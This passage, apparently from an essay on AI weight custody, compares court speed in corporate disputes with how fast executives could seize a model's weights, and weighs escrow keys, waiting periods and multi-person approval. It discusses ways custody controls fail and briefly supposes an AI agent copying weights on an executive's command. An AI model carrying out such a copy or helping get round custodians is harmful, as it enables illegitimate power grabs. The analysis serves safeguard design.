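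A regulator with powers like a bank regulator's could take over an AI company's approval system overnight, but only if legislators had granted those powers beforehand and the regulator already knew where the weights were. The takeover would also give the regulator less control than it would at a bank. A depositor's balance is an entry in the bank's records, so whoever controls the records controls the balance, but an executive with a copy of the weights can use it without the company's records. A government able to seize the strongest model overnight would also be a danger, for the same reasons that a custody statute should not let officials unlock the weights.

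### How long compliance takes

Zhang's suspension took effect quickly in Europe but split the company. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites on October 4, 2025. After the court imposed its measures that month, a rift opened between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company, according to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary of its February 2026 ruling. Carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended the government's own order after 50 days, partly to help talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in force.

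By November 2026, the court-appointed officials in charge said that Wingtech and local managers had effectively separated the Chinese subsidiaries from the group, and that Wingtech controlled them. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on November 11 the court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the business and to withdraw two claims it had filed in a Chinese court. Wingtech says most of these obligations carry a fine of €5 million for each violation or day, up to €100 million per obligation. A company that violated one obligation every day would reach that limit in 20 days, and could then keep violating it without further fines.

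Wingtech replied that it would appeal, that the ruling had no factual basis, and that the order had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). After more than 13 months of Dutch orders, the court's officials still had not gained control of the Chinese factories. An AI company with a data center abroad could split in the same way if the local managers and courts supported its leadership.

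The dismissed chief executive of Arm China, the Chinese affiliate of the British chip designer Arm, stayed in charge even longer. Its board voted in June 2020 to remove Allen Wu after an investigation found that he had not disclosed conflicts of interest. *Arm falls out with Arm China* (Manners, 2020) reported that Arm announced the dismissal on June 10, and that Arm China answered that Wu would remain chairman and chief executive. Wu took control of the company seal, the stamp that makes its documents official, according to TechNode (2022). He stayed in charge until April 29, 2022, almost 23 months after the vote, when Arm (2022) and the other main shareholders announced that the authorities in Shenzhen had registered a new legal representative.

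The injunction in Anthropic's case was easier to obey. Agencies that had switched Claude off could switch it back on, and Lin ordered the government to certify compliance by April 6, 11 days after her ruling. However, one of Anthropic's partners had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a security risk under a second law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington, in a separate case, upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25, a month after Lin struck down the other.

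| Dispute | Time to first order | Time to compliance |
|---|---|---|
| CBS, 2018 | 2 days after filing, lasting one day | The controller changed the bylaws before the order; the parties later settled |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No order | The board gave way in about 5 days |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Between 0 and 6 days after filing | Within days in Europe; still incomplete in China after 13 months |
| Arm China, 2020 | A board vote, not a court order | Almost 23 months |
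| Anthropic and the Defense Department, 2026 | 17 days after filing | In force a week later, with a compliance report due 11 days after the order |
| Emergency arbitration | About 5 to 17 days under the two sets of rules | Needs a court if the losing side refuses |
| First Republic, 2023 | No court order needed | The same morning |

### Who has to sue first

Wu could wait because he had the seal. Arm and its partners had the votes, but they had to persuade somebody to act against him, and he stayed in charge while they tried. In a weight custody dispute, the side that holds what is needed to use the weights can likewise wait.

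If the custodians and an escrow holder have the keys, the leadership has to sue to get them. The weights stay locked while the lawyers exchange documents, the judge considers the case and the loser appeals, so delay protects the arrangement. Anthropic's lawsuit took 171 days from filing to judgment, even without a trial. The leadership could ask for an emergency order to unlock the weights, but judges are reluctant to grant orders they cannot reverse.

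If custody exists only in a document, the company can already use the weights, and the custodians have to sue. Even with an excellent case, they may lose the weights while waiting for a hearing. The leadership would then have the model for the same 171 days, unless a judge granted an emergency order and people obeyed it.

Holding the keys gives the custodians an advantage, but it could be expensive for the company. If delay costs the company $10 million a day, as in the earlier example, 171 days would cost about $1.7 billion, even if the custodians turned out to be wrong. Delay would therefore also protect corrupt or stubborn custodians. The company might use the time to train a substitute model or distill one from the original's answers, and custody of the old weights would not prevent this.

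Most real arrangements would fall somewhere between the two. A model that serves customers has to be in the memory of the company's servers in usable form, so the company partly holds the weights even if outsiders hold the keys to the stored files. If the custodians issued keys that expired each week, any server that restarted or loaded the model after that would need a new key, and the leadership could not keep a large service running for long without the custodians. An engineer with access to a server's memory could still copy the weights from it, unless hardware and software that block such copying were in place before the dispute began.

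### The three moves in days

The illustrative figures below assume that the example company is listed on a stock exchange, that its custody rule exists only on paper, and that the custodians have lawyers ready. In move (a), the board ends custody by a resolution, wrongly claiming that it doesn't need the custody share's vote. In (b), the board dismisses Carol without valid cause, and her replacement approves a copy of the weights. In (c), an executive has someone secretly copy the weights.

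| Move | Detection | Filing | Order | Compliance | Total | Time the leadership needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) End custody | 4 days, when the company discloses it | 1 day | 2 days | 1 day | 8 days | 1 day |
| (b) Replace Carol | None, since she knows at once | 2 days | 2 days | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day |
| (c) Copy in secret | 60 days | 3 days | 2 days | Unknown | More than 65 days | 3 hours |

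The custodians are too late in every case, even though each judge acts as quickly as Bouchard did. Ruling on (c) in one day instead of two would only cut the total from 65 days to 64. If an automatic alert told the custodians about the copy within an hour, the total would fall to about five days, which is still far longer than three hours.

Now suppose that nobody can decrypt the weights without a key held by an escrow holder. In (a), the holder refuses to release the key under the new terms until the foundation signs or a judge rules. In (b), the holder rejects the key of Carol's replacement for the same reason. The leadership has to sue, which takes something like 171 days instead of one, while the custodians still need only five to eight days to bring their own case. In (c), the executive's engineer gets an encrypted file that is useless without the key. The leadership can still win quickly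 if someone can copy the weights in usable form from an old backup or a server.

These totals apply only when the leadership has broken a rule, since a lawful change gives the custodians nothing to sue over.

### What a 30-day wait changes

A waiting period gives custodians some of the same protection without requiring them to hold anything. Suppose the agreement delays any change to the arrangement or its custodians until 30 days after the custodians and the foundation receive written notice. In (a), the custodians would learn of the resolution on the day the board passed it and need four days in total instead of eight. The leadership would need 30 days instead of one, so the custodians would have 26 days to spare. In (b), they would have 25.

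That margin is smaller than it looks, because an emergency order lasts only until a fuller hearing. Anthropic got its preliminary injunction 27 days after Trump's post, so a 30-day wait would have left three days to spare. But Lin delayed the injunction by seven days, so it took effect on day 34, after the wait would have ended. A 60-day wait would be safer. Better still, the wait could continue automatically while a lawsuit over the change was pending. The leadership would then have to ask the judge to shorten it.

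The waiting period must apply to changes in the waiting rule itself. Otherwise, the board could cut the 30 days to zero by a resolution that takes effect immediately and dismiss Carol the same day. An emergency exception would be almost as dangerous if the chief executive could declare the emergency. The notice also has to go to someone with a reason to object, because 30 days' warning is worthless if it reaches only custodians whom the leadership has already won over.

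Waiting periods can also work against the people who need protection. National Amusements required CBS's directors to hold two meetings at least twenty business days apart, which would have stopped them from acting quickly against it. The wait should therefore apply only to changes that weaken custody. Adding a safeguard should take effect at once, and so should suspending a custodian suspected of selling her vote, as long as nobody takes her place.

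The waiting period does not prevent (c), secret copying of the weights, because an executive willing to do that will not give notice. It also depends on the leadership obeying it unless the approval software enforces it, which the software could do by rejecting a new custodian's key until 30 days after the foundation has confirmed receiving notice. An executive would then have to break a technical control, which takes longer than ignoring a contract clause and is more likely to trigger an alert.

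### Hours or months

People who trust the courts can point out that copying a file does not by itself give anyone power. The coups that Forethought describes would probably take months, and large-scale use of a model needs a data center, which a court can usually reach. The Nexperia case gives this view some support. By the minister's account, Zhang planned to close or shrink the European sites once he had moved enough knowledge and resources abroad. His colleagues and the government noticed while the sites were still operating and had time to act.

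But weights are much easier to move than chip factories. Zhang's colleagues could see his plans affecting equipment, budgets and jobs, while copying a terabyte of weights might leave only a line in a log. Someone who expects a seizure to take hours can also point to OpenAI's crisis, which ended before a court could have held a hearing, and to National Amusements, which changed bylaws while a judge was waiting to hear the case.

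Courts would probably be too slow to stop executives from taking the weights, which could take hours. But using the weights to gain lasting power would probably take weeks or months. In that time, a court could forbid cloud providers to run the copy, suspend the executives' access to the company's systems, and make employees testify. The court can do this only if somebody knows that the copy exists. Courts may also have less time as models improve, since a stronger model could do more of the planning and hacking itself, and do it faster.

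A company is safer planning for a seizure that takes hours than for one that takes months. Locking up the weights might add keys and delays that turn out to be unnecessary, but relying on the courts would be a mistake nobody could undo if the seizure took only an afternoon.

### Whether subordinates would obey

How long the leadership needs also depends on how many people have to help and whether they agree to. The federal agencies' response to Trump's post is discouraging. On the same Friday, the General Services Administration announced it was suspending all Anthropic models on its AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Six months later, Lin ruled that Trump's and Hegseth's actions were unlawful retaliation.

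The comparison is inexact, because an engineer whom the chief executive asks to copy the weights at midnight, without telling anyone, has much better reason to suspect wrongdoing than the officials did. The officials' order came publicly from the president, who cited national security, and few of them could have been sure it was illegal. Switching off a product also seems harmless compared with handing one person the company's strongest model. Still, the agencies complied before a court ruled, and a frightened engineer might too.

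Employees may also prefer their boss to the people trying to remove him. Clarke (2022), in *ARM China staff post open letter pledging loyalty to Allen Wu*, reported that Arm China's staff published a letter opposing Wu's removal even after Shenzhen had registered his replacement. Most of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman. According to the officials running Nexperia, its managers in China helped Wingtech separate the Chinese business. The employees in all three cases had to keep working with the people around them, and in Nexperia's case the Dutch court was thousands of miles away.

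Fear of a later court order can still hinder a seizure that needs several people. Suppose the leadership needs four engineers, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four agree is about 24%. If clear rules and the risk of personal punishment raise each engineer's chance of refusing to 60%, the chance that all four agree falls to about 3%. With only one engineer, the same change would reduce the leadership's chance of success from 70% to 40%. The leadership's real chances would be higher, because it can choose the most loyal people and ask someone else when one refuses. But the example suggests that a company gains more from requiring several people to act together than from relying on any one of them to refuse.

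Engineers also have to know about the threat of punishment before the chief executive asks them to copy the weights. The company should tell everyone with access to the weights, in writing, that no executive can authorize a copy without three custodians, so that nobody can later claim they thought the order was proper. Engineers should also know that any attempt to decrypt the weights automatically alerts the custodians, since people are less likely to fear punishment for something they expect to stay secret.

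These threats will matter less as AI systems take over the engineers' work. A chief executive who can tell an AI agent to copy the weights does not need to persuade four people, and an agent cannot be jailed for contempt. Some models may refuse, but the leadership may be able to retrain them or use a different one. The approval system should therefore require the custodians' approval for a command whether it comes from an AI agent or the chief executive.
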